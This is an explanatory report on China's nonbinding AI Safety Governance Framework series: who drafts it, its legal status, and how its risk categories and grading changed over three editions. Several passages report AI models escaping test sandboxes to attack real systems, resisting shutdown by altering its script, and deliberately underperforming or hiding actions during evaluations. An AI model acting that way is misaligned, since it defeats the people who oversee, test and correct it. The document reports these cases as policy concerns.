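# China's nonbinding AI governance frameworks: drafting, legal status and influence

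## The institutions and types of rule behind the frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is a guidance document in which a Chinese standards committee, TC260, lists the risks of artificial intelligence and recommends measures against them. TC260 has published three editions, in September of 2024, 2025 and 2026. No one in China is legally required to follow them, and ignoring them carries no penalty of its own. Other nonbinding official Chinese texts on AI include statements of ethical principle, security guides for engineers and voluntary technical standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare the second edition with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary. They think Chinese bodies are likely to turn such guidance into binding standards and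 regulation much faster than US bodies.

### Who answers to whom

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. According to SESEC's *Who is who in the Chinese standardization*, a guide from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, the CAC formulates cybersecurity regulations and policies and guides the work of TC260. The CAC is a state body, but the same organisation also serves as the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and it uses either name depending on the occasion.

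Because of this double identity, English sources correctly give two different names for one issuer of the opinions on cybersecurity standards that Chinese authorities released on 12 August 2016. Mondaq's *China Releases Guidelines To Strengthen Cybersecurity Standardisation* lists the CAC, along with the standards administration and the quality inspectorate of the time, while China Justice Observer's *Several Opinions on Strengthening National Network Security Standardization (2016)* lists the Party commission's office. The opinions gave TC260 its present position by making it solely responsible for national cybersecurity standards, where practice had until then varied from place to place.

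The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is responsible for national standards in general. It works with its parent body, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), under authority from the State Council, China's cabinet. SAC reviews ministries' proposals for mandatory standards, assigns those standards their numbers, and develops the voluntary national standards.

TC260, in full the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC, is formally one of SAC's committees. It appears in older English texts as the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee. By April 2026 it had published over 400 national standards and was developing more than 80 others, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). Its secretariat is in another part of the government, at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which is under the Ministry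 of Industry and Information Technology according to Connectivity Standards Alliance's *China Electronics Standardization Institute*.

Accounts differ on who controls the committee. Sheehan and Singer describe it as an organisation under the CAC, while the lawyers Stratford and Luo, writing about draft standards of December 2016, said that SAC and the CAC supervised it jointly. Formally, TC260 answers to SAC, which gives its standards their legal standing as national standards. In practice it answers to the CAC. The clearest evidence of this is that SESEC (2026), in its agenda of a March 2026 committee meeting, lists TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, as a deputy director of the CAC. Having a senior official of the regulator as chairman is one reason to treat the committee's voluntary guidance as more than the opinion of a group of engineers.

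CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, monitors cyber incidents and coordinates the response to them. Sheehan and Singer also place it under the CAC. It published Framework 2.0 with TC260, and Open Legal Blog Archive's *New AI Safety Governance Framework Unveiled* (2025) credits it with developing that edition alongside various AI institutions.

### From statute to advice

Chinese officials can use at least eight kinds of text to influence how companies build or use AI. The table lists them from most to least binding.

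| Instrument | Who issues it | Binding? | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Cybersecurity Law, with an article on AI since the 2025 amendment |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes | Network Data Security Management Regulations (2024), which cover training data for generative AI |
| Departmental rule | CAC and other ministry-level bodies | Yes | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) |
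| Mandatory national standard (GB) | SAMR and SAC, on a ministry's proposal | Yes | GB 45438-2025, labelling of AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | SAMR and SAC | Not by itself | GB/T 45654-2025, basic security requirements for generative AI services |
| Guiding technical document (GB/Z) | SAMR and SAC | No | GB/Z 185-2026, identity of AI agents |
| Practice guide | TC260 | No | AI browser security guide (draft, July 2026) |
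| Framework | TC260 | No | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) |

The table lists two systems in one column. The legal scholars Xi Rui and Liu Jingwei (郗 and 柳, 2026) divide China's cybersecurity rules into legal norms, meaning laws, regulations and departmental rules, and technical standards. The two are connected when a legal text cites a standard, which then supplies the detail. A recommended standard can gain legal effect through such a citation, or through a regulator, a contract or a company's own public declaration.

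A text's rank is also a poor guide to how much a company must do under it. The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law ranks highest, but it mostly commits the state to supporting research, building computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening oversight. The CAC's Interim Measures of 2023, two levels down, give far more detail on what a chatbot service must do, and the technical standards give more still.

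The code of a national standard shows its legal status. GB stands for *guobiao*, national standard. The T in GB/T comes from *tuijian*, to recommend, and the Z in GB/Z from *zhidao*, to guide. SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists GB 46864-2025, on wiping information from electronic products, among GB/T entries such as GB/T 47020-2026, on the data format for listing a program's software components. A manufacturer must follow the GB standard, but the standards system itself does not require it to follow the GB/T one.

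A rule often comes with a matching technical standard. In December 2025 the CAC published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interaction, and it issued the final measures, a departmental rule, in April 2026. TC260's working group on AI security has been preparing a mandatory standard to accompany them. SESEC reports that the group's leaders expect approval for publication in April 2027, which would leave companies with the rule but not the standard for about a year.

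Practice guides are TC260's quickest instruments. They are short and do not have the status of national standards, and the committee can publish one while a product is still new. Its consultation on security in AI browsers ran for two weeks from 29 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on AI Browser Security Practice*, 2026). A guide can also serve as a first draft of something more formal. TC260 published a draft practice guide on home security cameras in March 2026, and a proposal for a national standard building on it followed within weeks.

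A framework is at the bottom because it is the most general. It surveys the risks of AI as a whole and suggests what developers, service providers, users and the government might each do about them, so nobody can test a product against it the way an engineer can test a camera against a practice guide.

One subject can appear at several levels at once, as AI agents currently do. These are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Framework 3.0 covers them. The South Korean news site OhmyNews, in its article *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, gives GB/Z 185-2026 as the code of a document on agent identity. The Z would mark it as guidance for a technology still too young for a full standard. But the CAC has proposed a mandatory standard on basic security requirements for agents, and the telecoms company China Mobile is leading the drafting. SESEC reports objections that the term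 "intelligent agent" lacks a clear definition and that binding requirements at this stage could hold back innovation. So there is disagreement about which type of instrument to use, separate from what the text should contain.

Some official documents do not fit the table. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry jointly issued a text that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, calls it "policy" in one sentence and "rules" in the next. Ministries often issue joint policy documents of this kind. These documents carry the authority of the bodies that sign them but are not necessarily departmental rules, and an English news report is seldom enough to determine whether a text is one or the other.

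### One word for safety and security

The Chinese title of the Framework contains the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security", so English translators have to choose between them. TC260's own translation is "AI Safety Governance Framework", while the lawyer Mark (2024) uses "security" in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a short notice published on the day of release, uses "safety" in its headline and "security" in the sentence below it.

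The choice between "safety" and "security" matters because English-speaking specialists now use the words for different things. "AI safety" suggests accidents, unreliable systems and, at the extreme, machines that escape human control, while "AI security" suggests hackers, theft and hostile states. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, commentators took the new name as a change of priorities. In Chinese, both names would usually use the same word, *anquan*.

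The official English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) translates the same Chinese word as both "safety" and "security". The title uses "safety", the opening principles call for "equal emphasis on development and security", and one heading refers to "safety and security risks". One sentence about AI-generated content mentions the "safety" of citizens' lives and property, then "national security" and "ideological security". A Chinese reader sees the same word three times in that sentence and reads it as a list of related things, but in English the sentence appears to change subject halfway through.

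This affects how foreigners judge the document. TC260 listed among inherent AI safety risks the danger that "certain countries" might use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. This is an ordinary entry under *anquan*, which includes a secure supply of chips, but readers who expect a text on AI safety in the English sense are likely to take it as a political complaint that does not belong in a technical paper. Readers who approach the text as a "security" framework may just as easily expect censorship and cyberdefence, and miss the paragraph on AI that copies itself, acquires outside resources and attempts to take control from humans.

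TC260 supplied the English version itself, so "safety" in the title is an official choice. Its reason for choosing the word is harder to establish. Foreign governments and researchers were using "safety" for their own AI meetings and institutes at the time, and TC260 may have wanted to be read alongside them, or may simply have copied current English usage. Chinese diplomats also mix "safety" and "security". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of holding to "the bottom line of security" and, in the same sentence, of keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

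### From ethical principles to a risk framework

Chinese bodies were publishing nonbinding guidance on AI well before TC260 did. On 17 June 2019, an expert committee set up by the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the *Governance Principles for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. The eight principles include fairness, respect for privacy, shared responsibility and "agile governance", the idea that rules should change as fast as the technology does. The fifth principle is that AI should be *anquan* and controllable.

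The same committee followed with the longer *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* on 25 September 2021. It contains six general requirements and eighteen more specific ones for those who manage, develop, supply and use AI. Under the norms, people should be able to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with an AI system or halt its operation at any time, so that AI stays under human control. The same concern appears in Framework 2.0, where TC260 recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, according to Sheehan and Singer.

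Xi Jinping, the head of state, then announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in a speech to foreign leaders at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The Initiative is a short diplomatic statement with no more legal force than the earlier texts. It calls for a people-centred approach, AI that serves good ends, risk levels and testing, an equal voice for developing countries, and discussion within the United Nations of an international body to govern AI. It also opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the global AI supply chain.

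TC260 states in the opening paragraph of Framework 1.0 that it wrote the document to implement the Initiative, and mentions neither the 2019 principles nor the 2021 norms. The entry on export restrictions, which refers to "unilateral coercive measures" and disruption of the global supply chain, repeats the Initiative's language almost phrase for phrase, so a foreign policy position became an item in a technical list of risks. The Framework also draws on the older texts, and includes "agile governance" among its principles. But responsibility had passed from the science ministry's ethicists and researchers to the cyber regulator's standards committee, and the form changed too. The earlier documents state values, while the Framework pairs risks with countermeasures, which is closer to the way a standards body works and much easier to turn into a standard.

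TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024. Framework 2.0 followed at the national Cybersecurity Week in Kunming, on 15 September 2025 according to GMT8 Press' *Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" 2.0 released* (2025). Framework 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the same annual event, held in Jinan according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In the official announcement, reprinted in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the authorities again presented the series as a way of carrying out Xi's Initiative. A day later, Guo cited the new edition when reporters asked him about American warnings over AI.

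## How a framework is drafted and released

The official announcements of the Framework are only a few paragraphs long, so readers have to infer parts of the drafting process. The outline is clear enough, though, and Framework 3.0, the newest edition, is a good example of the whole process.

### The making of Framework 3.0

According to the CAC's notice, which Xinhua reprinted, TC260 organised the drafting "under the guidance" of the CAC. The notice does not give the start date, the CAC's instructions or the name of whoever approved the final text. "Guidance" is a stock phrase in Chinese official writing and can mean anything from a detailed brief to approval of the finished text. In this case, one of the CAC's deputy directors also chaired TC260.

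TC260 then brought in the drafters. In its notice, the CAC names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which is a research institute under the CAC, and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre. It describes the others only as professional institutions, research institutes and companies. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains almost the same sentence without the two names. TC260 thanks its contributors on an acknowledgements page at the end of both the Chinese and English texts.

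OhmyNews reports that 26 research institutes, universities and companies contributed, but it gives no source for the figure. Neither the CAC's notice nor the preface gives a total. The reporter may have counted the names in the acknowledgements, since the article mentions universities and the notice does not. The figure is unconfirmed unless it matches that list.

One passage suggests the drafters were still changing the text late in the summer. In a box on unexpected behaviour, TC260 describes models that escaped an isolated test environment and broke into real outside systems to raise their test scores. The box names no company, but the description fits the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. If TC260 had that case in mind, it appeared in official guidance about two months after it became news.

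TC260 publishes the Chinese and English versions in a single file, so both had to be ready on the same day. The Chinese text and its acknowledgements end on page 48, and the English runs from there to page 130. The translation looks hurried in places. Its contents list translates one Chinese term for a category of risk as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, and it misspells "management". The English version still gives foreign officials wording they can quote as TC260's own.

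TC260 released the document, like the two earlier editions, at Cybersecurity Week, an annual public-awareness campaign, and the CAC posted its notice on WeChat. The campaign takes place in September, so everyone involved knows the drafting deadline well in advance.

### Who made each edition

TC260 organised the drafting of the first and third editions, and CNCERT-CC organised that of the second.

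| | Framework 1.0 | Framework 2.0 | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released at Cybersecurity Week | September 2024, Guangzhou | September 2025, Kunming | September 2026, Jinan |
| Publisher | TC260 | TC260 and CNCERT-CC | TC260 |
| Organiser of the drafting | TC260 | CNCERT-CC | TC260 |
| Contributors | Contents list has no acknowledgements page | Acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei | Two CAC institutes named in the notice, others thanked in the acknowledgements |
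| Who explained it in public | TC260 | An official of CNCERT-CC | Staff of the two CAC institutes |

Outsiders know least about how the first edition was written. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, describes a process led by TC260 that gathered views from across the AI community and aimed at consensus. That may well be right, but TC260 lists no acknowledgements in the contents of the 2024 text, so readers have no list of names to check it against. The committee also presented the document to the press itself, and China Daily (2024) quotes nobody else in its opening paragraphs on the release.

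CNCERT-CC, the computer emergency response centre, took over organising the drafting for the second edition. According to the CAC's announcement, which Geopolitechs translated, CNCERT-CC brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write the text, and the result was a "technical document" of TC260. This edition also had the best-known contributors. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements, alongside universities, research laboratories and the most influential technical organisations close to the government. They see the project as a way for the party-state to work out its views on a new technology before it decides on a policy.

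CNCERT-CC does not appear on the title page of the third edition, or among the organisations that the CAC singled out. The CAC gave no reason in its notice. The change probably matters less than it seems to, because the CAC moved the work from CNCERT-CC to the Academy and the support centre, and all three are under the CAC. Companies and outside researchers contributed both times.

Accounts of the same edition can also disagree about whose document it is. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* names TC260 as the only publisher of the second edition. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, attributes the drafting to "the Chinese government", with institutions and leading companies as collaborators. *China Daily* likewise reports that the government issued Framework 3.0.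 The newspapers' descriptions are loose but have some basis, since TC260 is part of the state and the CAC guided the work. However, a foreign reader who relies on them will probably give the text more political weight than one who relies on the title page.

### The longer route to a national standard

A national standard goes through more stages, and each one creates a record. Someone proposes a project, and SAC decides whether to approve it. A working group then writes a draft, usually under a technical committee such as TC260. The draft goes out for public comment, and the drafters must address the comments. Specialists then review the revised text. If it passes, the standards authorities approve it, number it and issue it.

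Risk grading illustrates the difference between drafting a framework and drafting a formal standard. CNCERT-CC's drafters wrote a system of risk grades into Framework 2.0, which TC260 released as finished guidance in September 2025. Ten days later, according to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 invited organisations to apply to help write a formal standard on the same subject. SESEC, which passed the invitation on to experts, gives the standard's title as *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. The announcements of the Framework, by contrast, mention only participants whom the organiser had brought together.

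A framework does not need SAC's project approval at the start, does not go through the formal review required of a national standard, and does not receive an official number at the end. Senior officials at the CAC and TC260 presumably read each edition before release, and the contributors may have argued over several drafts, but any such review or debate was private.

TC260 most likely did not hold an open consultation on any of the three editions. Neither the CAC's notices on Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 nor TC260's preface to the latest edition mentions one. Sheehan and Singer, SESEC and Geopolitechs all wrote about the second edition in some detail without referring to a public draft. These omissions are weak evidence, but a consultation on such a prominent text would have put a draft into circulation months before release, and these analysts would have read it.

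In Framework 1.0, TC260 wrote that control measures would need continuous updating and that it would "invite all stakeholders to refine the governance framework". The document was already final, so this was an invitation to help with later versions. It is the only sentence in the framework that a reader could take for a consultation, and the passage gives no address or closing date for comments.

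The Framework's nonbinding status cannot explain the lack of a consultation either. TC260 put a draft of its guide to security in AI browsers out for comment, although that guide is also voluntary.

### What the short route buys, and what it costs

The main advantage of a framework is speed. In an interview for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, described three editions in three years as governance in "small steps, run fast". His example was AI agents. He said large models moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks around the end of 2025, and by the following September TC260 had given agents their own risk category. Formal standards take longer, as shown by the year's gap between the CAC's rule on human-like AI and its matching standard.

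Li Yangchun, deputy director of an institute within the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, made a similar point in a later CCTV News report. He said that China had set up a mechanism for "running alongside" the technology so that the Framework would change in step with it. Li works for one of the organisations that drafted the text, so he was unlikely to call it slow, but the dates support his claim.

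Yearly revision is also practical only because the document is voluntary. If a mandatory standard changed every September, companies would have to redesign and retest their products each time, and many would still be doing so when the next version came out. TC260 can try out a new category of risk in the Framework, see whether specialists find it useful and reword it a year later.

Another benefit is access to people who know how the systems fail. A company that trains large models will usually learn about a new kind of failure before a regulator does. It may also speak more freely in a drafting group than in a public submission that competitors and journalists can read. This is a legitimate reason to draft in private, but without minutes or published comments, outsiders cannot tell how candid the companies were.

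Because the drafting is private, outsiders cannot trace who influenced what. Alibaba publishes open models and Huawei makes AI chips, and Framework 2.0 covers both the risks of open models and the danger of losing access to foreign chips. Either company might have shaped those passages, softened them or had nothing to do with them. The acknowledgements show only that both took part. The academics' influence is also unclear. Sheehan and Singer describe the drafting group as bringing together many of the country's leading experts, while according to Geopolitechs, much of China's academic debate on AI has had little effect on policy. They could both be right if the influential experts are the ones the CAC invites, but a list of contributors doesn't show how much influence those experts had.

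Outsiders also cannot see objections to a framework's draft. SESEC could report the objections to the proposed mandatory standard for AI agents. Framework 3.0 has an appendix on managing the risks of agents, and some contributors may have raised similar objections, but TC260 has published neither objections nor its answers to them. A small company or foreign developer outside the drafting group would have first seen the appendix on the day of release.

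The people involved in drafting voice public criticism only after release, if at all. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's support centre, which helped write the text, told CCTV News that the country still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the reliability of models' safeguards. He also wanted better coordination where AI safety overlaps with fields such as data security and personal information protection. These remarks are useful, and a public consultation would have let other specialists answer them while the wording could still be changed.

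On balance, the short route suits the Framework because a survey of risks soon goes out of date. It is less suitable when a passage starts to function as a requirement, because the affected companies had no chance to object during drafting. TC260 could fix much of this problem with little extra work by publishing a draft each July and a summary of the comments in September.

### Why the CAC works through a committee

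The CAC, China's most powerful internet regulator, puts a lot of effort into the Framework even though it cannot enforce it. Around the release of the second edition, Geopolitechs attributed this to the CAC having become cautious after its rules on generative AI and being in no hurry to make new binding law. In its account, the CAC kept its influence by relying on TC260's technical strength and on the Framework's annual updates.

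There is convincing evidence that the CAC influences the frameworks. It guided the second and third editions and chose its own institutes to help write the latest one. One of its deputy directors chairs TC260, the standards committee. The CAC also publishes the texts on its website, and the releases take place at its annual event.

The Framework can also extend the CAC's influence into areas where it has limited authority. Sheehan and Singer point out that the drafters of Framework 2.0 want sector regulators to adopt its risk grades and adapt them to their own fields. The CAC does not run hospitals or railways, and other ministries might resent an order from it. A technical scheme from a standards committee is easier for them to accept, and if they do, they will be grading AI on a scale the CAC helped design.

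The claim about fewer binding rules has held up less well. It fairly described the mood in September 2025, although a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content had just taken effect. Since then the CAC has issued its measures on human-like AI services and proposed a mandatory standard for agents. A regulator using guidance to avoid making law would not have done either, so the Framework looks more like an addition to binding rules than a replacement.

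Sheehan and Singer's explanation fits the later evidence better. They think China's AI policy community is counting on technical standards and model testing, which experts can revise often and which burden industry less than new regulation. On that view, the CAC uses TC260 mainly because the technology is still changing. It can put an idea into the Framework first and save binding rules for problems it understands well enough, or considers urgent enough, to regulate. The CAC is probably motivated by both control and caution. The timing of its binding rules since 2025 suggests that it chooses when to make law out of caution, while its control over TC260 gives it a say in the guidance that comes before.

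## What the three editions say

All three editions share a structure. TC260 opens with principles, sorts AI risks into classes and proposes technical countermeasures. It then adds wider measures for government and industry, and safety guidelines for the people who build, deploy and use AI. In its notice on Framework 3.0, which Xinhua reprinted, the CAC called the core of this method "risk classification, technical response, comprehensive governance".

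### How the parts connect

Framework 1.0 shows the connections most clearly because it ends with a table matching each of its 26 risks to countermeasures. For hallucination, where a model presents something untrue as fact, TC260's technical recommendations are to make the model's reasoning easier to explain and to follow secure standards throughout development. Its governance recommendations are research on explainability and a system of responsible development. Under the guidelines, service providers should make sure users understand how accurate a product is, and users in key sectors such as health should not rely completely on AI when they make decisions.

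The principles at the front are broad and change little. Framework 1.0 (2024) has four: an inclusive but prudent attitude to innovation, agile governance, a combination of technology and management, and international openness. Framework 3.0 (2026) keeps these and adds a fifth, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Both editions make the innovative development of AI a priority. Framework 1.0 promises timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Framework 3.0 also covers threats to the survival and development of humanity, and calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. These additions match larger changes later in the text, so they are probably more than boilerplate.

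The state is responsible for many of the governance measures. Framework 1.0 has ten, including registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passes a threshold, setting rules for labelling AI output, sharing information about incidents and training specialists. Framework 3.0 has five broader headings. According to CCTV News, the latest edition makes government departments responsible for improving rules, standards and monitoring, and companies responsible for building safety into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal.

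TC260 has also reorganised the guidelines. In 2024 it wrote separate lists for model developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. In 2026 it arranged the guidelines by activity: developing models, building and deploying applications, running them, and using them. This suits organisations with more than one role. A bank that adapts an open model, runs it on its own servers and gives it to its staff can now look up each activity without first deciding whether it counts as a developer or a user.

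### Inherent, application and derivative risks

Framework 1.0 divides risks into two classes, inherent risks and application risks. The law scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that Framework 2.0 paid more attention to derivative risks, such as effects on employment and ethics. Framework 3.0 makes derivative risks a separate class.

Inherent risks come from weaknesses in the technology itself, meaning the models, algorithms, data and computing systems. TC260's examples include unreliable safety mechanisms and synthetic data. Outsiders have difficulty auditing the safety mechanisms in a closed model, which the developer alone designs. If a model is open, anyone who downloads it may be able to remove or weaken these mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy. Synthetic data is training material produced artificially. If developers repeatedly train a model on poor synthetic data, the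 model loses rare information and its existing errors accumulate.

Application risks arise when people put AI to use. For instance, if an AI agent's memory of earlier work is wrong, or an attacker has corrupted it, the agent may make bad decisions long afterwards. TC260 also covers embodied AI, which controls a physical body such as a robot or vehicle. In a warehouse full of robots, a fault in one machine or in their coordination protocol can spread until the whole system stops.

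Derivative risks are the effects of AI on society, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 also includes AI escaping human control in its definition. OhmyNews lists constraints on carbon neutrality among the concerns in Framework 3.0, and these constraints would count as derivative risks.

The classes overlap. TC260 describes models that break out of a test environment as unexpected model behaviour, which is an inherent risk. It also covers the same kind of event under application risks, as an autonomous cyberattack. If nobody could stop such a model, the result would be a derivative risk as well. The overlap matters mainly because TC260 also sorts its technical countermeasures by class, so an engineer worried about one incident may have to look for advice in several places.

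### What changed from one edition to the next

The table shows the main additions. Some of them develop ideas that TC260 had mentioned briefly before.

| Edition | Risks | Methods and measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | 26 risks in two classes, including weapons misuse and a possible future loss of control | Technical countermeasures, ten governance measures, guidelines for four audiences |
| 2.0 (2025) | Open-weight models, the spread of weapons knowledge, lower demand for labour, dependence on AI | Risk grading, principles for trustworthy AI, circuit breakers and one-click control |
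| 3.0 (2026) | Agents and embodied AI as separate categories, models that deceive evaluators or leave test environments, AI that improves itself | Regulatory sandboxes, an appendix on managing the risks of agents |

Open-weight models have internal parameters that anyone can download and modify. Framework 1.0 recommended open-source release as one way to make the AI supply chain more secure. It warned that flaws in a foundation model could pass to products built on it, but did not single out open models. Sheehan and Singer consider Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warned that flaws in an open model could spread through the many products that use it, and that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Within a year, TC260 had gone from treating openness mainly as a way to improve security to treating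 it as a source of risk too. The change is notable because Chinese companies release many of the leading open models.

Framework 2.0's material on weapons is only partly new. Sheehan and Singer highlight a countermeasure that would keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. But TC260 had recommended this in almost the same words a year earlier, when it also warned that AI could help non-experts design such weapons. Framework 2.0 adds a fuller account of how the knowledge might spread. Sheehan and Singer quote its warning that extremists could obtain it through "retrieval-augmented generation", a technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers. This makes the old countermeasure look incomplete, because a model may still find a document through a search after a developer has removed it from the training data.

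TC260 became more direct about labour. The 2024 edition referred vaguely to changes in "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". According to Sheehan and Singer, the 2025 edition predicted a significant decline in demand for traditional labour. It also said that relying on AI could weaken people's ability to learn and do research independently, and that people could become emotionally dependent on AI systems that behave like humans.

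The treatment of loss of control has changed most over the three editions. TC260 put it last among the risks in Framework 1.0, under ethics, as something that might happen "in the future". Framework 2.0 put human control first in a new list of principles for trustworthy AI. In an explainer that Sheehan and Singer cite, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of that edition's most important updates. Framework 3.0 described behaviour the industry had already reported. Some models had refused to shut down and had altered or disabled the script meant to stop them. Others had recognised that they were being tested and, to get a more favourable result, had deliberately performed worse or hidden what they had done.

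The problem extends beyond American models. According to The Standard, researchers found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026. On 1 September, two weeks before TC260 released Framework 3.0, the senior CAC official Wang Lihong called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems.

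In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 goes further and discusses AI that improves itself. It sees signs that models can now learn and optimise on their own, which it says could speed up their development. It asks whether the speed and direction of progress might exceed what people can predict and control, but says only that the question needs attention and vigilance.

Framework 3.0 gives agents and embodied AI their own categories of risk. Wen explained the decision to CCTV News by saying that earlier information technology mostly carried behaviour and information from the physical world into the virtual one, whereas an agent's actions in the virtual world can now affect the physical one. Agents were not entirely new in 2026, however. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理* (2026), a two-part article by Chinese lawyers on the legal news site Mondaq, draws partly on Framework 2.0 for its definition of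 an agent.

In Framework 3.0, "sandbox" can mean the isolated computer environment from which some models have escaped, or a regulatory arrangement in which a company tries out a new product under supervision, with some room to make and correct mistakes. OhmyNews reports that the regulatory version comes with entry criteria for different sectors and conditions under which participants are exempt from liability. A voluntary framework cannot grant such an exemption, so regulators would have to set up the sandboxes before companies could rely on the exemption.

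### How the grading works

TC260's Framework 1.0 called for classifying AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and for a risk-based testing system, but it gave no method for determining the level of risk. Framework 2.0 added one. According to Sheehan and Singer, it grades a system by its level of intelligence, what it is used for and how widely it is used.

TC260 lists the same three factors in Framework 3.0 and ends the list with a Chinese word meaning "and so on", which leaves room for others. Graders should then match the countermeasures to the level they assign. OhmyNews reports that the five levels are new in Framework 3.0, with more detailed rules to follow for each industry.

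The grading scheme is short. Its appendix in the Chinese version of Framework 3.0 is three pages long, compared with nine for the appendix on agents. Sheehan and Singer found the 2025 version of the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". Until the formal standard and the sector rules exist, grades will depend heavily on the judgment of whoever assigns them.

### An invented case: the hospital agent

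Suppose a hospital installs an agent to order medication. It reads a patient's record and test results, proposes a drug and a dose, and sends the order to the pharmacy. A doctor has to approve each new prescription, but the agent can renew existing ones by itself.

The level of intelligence is already hard to judge. The underlying model may be able to write software and plan work over many hours, but in this hospital it does little more than fill in order forms. A grader who looks at the model's general ability will rate it higher than one who looks at how much freedom it has in the job. The second approach seems better for grading an application, but it assumes that the limits on the agent hold. If someone tricks the agent into using the hospital's other systems, its general ability becomes relevant again.

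The nature of the application looks simpler, because medication errors can kill and TC260 has treated areas that directly affect health as key sectors since 2024. But some of the agent's tasks, such as renewing a mild skin cream, are much less dangerous than others, such as calculating a chemotherapy dose. The hospital could give the whole agent one grade based on its most dangerous task, or grade each task separately and allow more automation for the safer ones.

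Each hospital could reasonably report that the agent operates at a small scale, perhaps a few hundred patients at a time, while the company that made it reports a very large scale. If the company has sold the agent to 300 hospitals, a faulty update could reach all their patients on the same day.

A headcount also doesn't capture how errors spread between agents. The lawyers' article on Mondaq describes a case in which someone contaminates a medical knowledge base. This leads a treatment agent to change a medication plan, and a nursing-coordination agent then carries the error into the care of many patients. Grading each agent alone would underestimate the risk.

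The grader must then combine the three judgments. The hospital might score each factor from one to five, with five the most serious, and give the agent three for intelligence, five for application and two for scale. The agent would be at level five if the hospital used the highest score, but at about level three if it used the average. TC260's principle on grading lists the factors without giving them weights. For medication, the highest score is the safer choice, because a fatal dose is just as serious for the patient who receives it when the agent serves few patients. But a hospital that wanted to launch quickly could argue for the average.

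In the second part of their Mondaq article, the lawyers propose their own simpler scheme, with four levels based mostly on what an agent can do and which data it handles. Agents that only read and summarise documents are at the bottom. Those that could have major legal, financial or safety effects, including agents that give treatment advice, are at the top. The hospital's agent would almost certainly be at the top level, with stricter approval, testing before launch and continuous monitoring. A hospital manager could apply this scheme in an afternoon, but it takes less account of scale, so a tool used in one village clinic could get the same grade as one used in every hospital in the country.

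### What the agent appendix would change

Once the hospital has a grade, the most practical guidance on what to do differently is in the appendix on agents. OhmyNews reports that TC260 recommends giving each agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, requiring human approval for high-risk operations, and withdrawing credentials and clearing up leftover processes when the agent is taken out of service.

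In the hospital, a unique identity means the records show whether a doctor or the agent renewed a prescription. Limited permissions would let the agent read a patient's list of allergies but not edit it. Clearing up leftover processes matters because if the hospital replaced the agent but forgot a scheduled task, the old software could go on renewing prescriptions that nobody was checking.

To require human approval, a hospital must again judge which operations are high-risk. Insulin and strong opioids are obvious candidates, but a list of drugs would miss a routine renewal that has become dangerous because the patient's kidneys have started to fail since the last one. The hospital would do better to require approval whenever important test results have changed, and that is a medical decision a standards committee cannot make for it.

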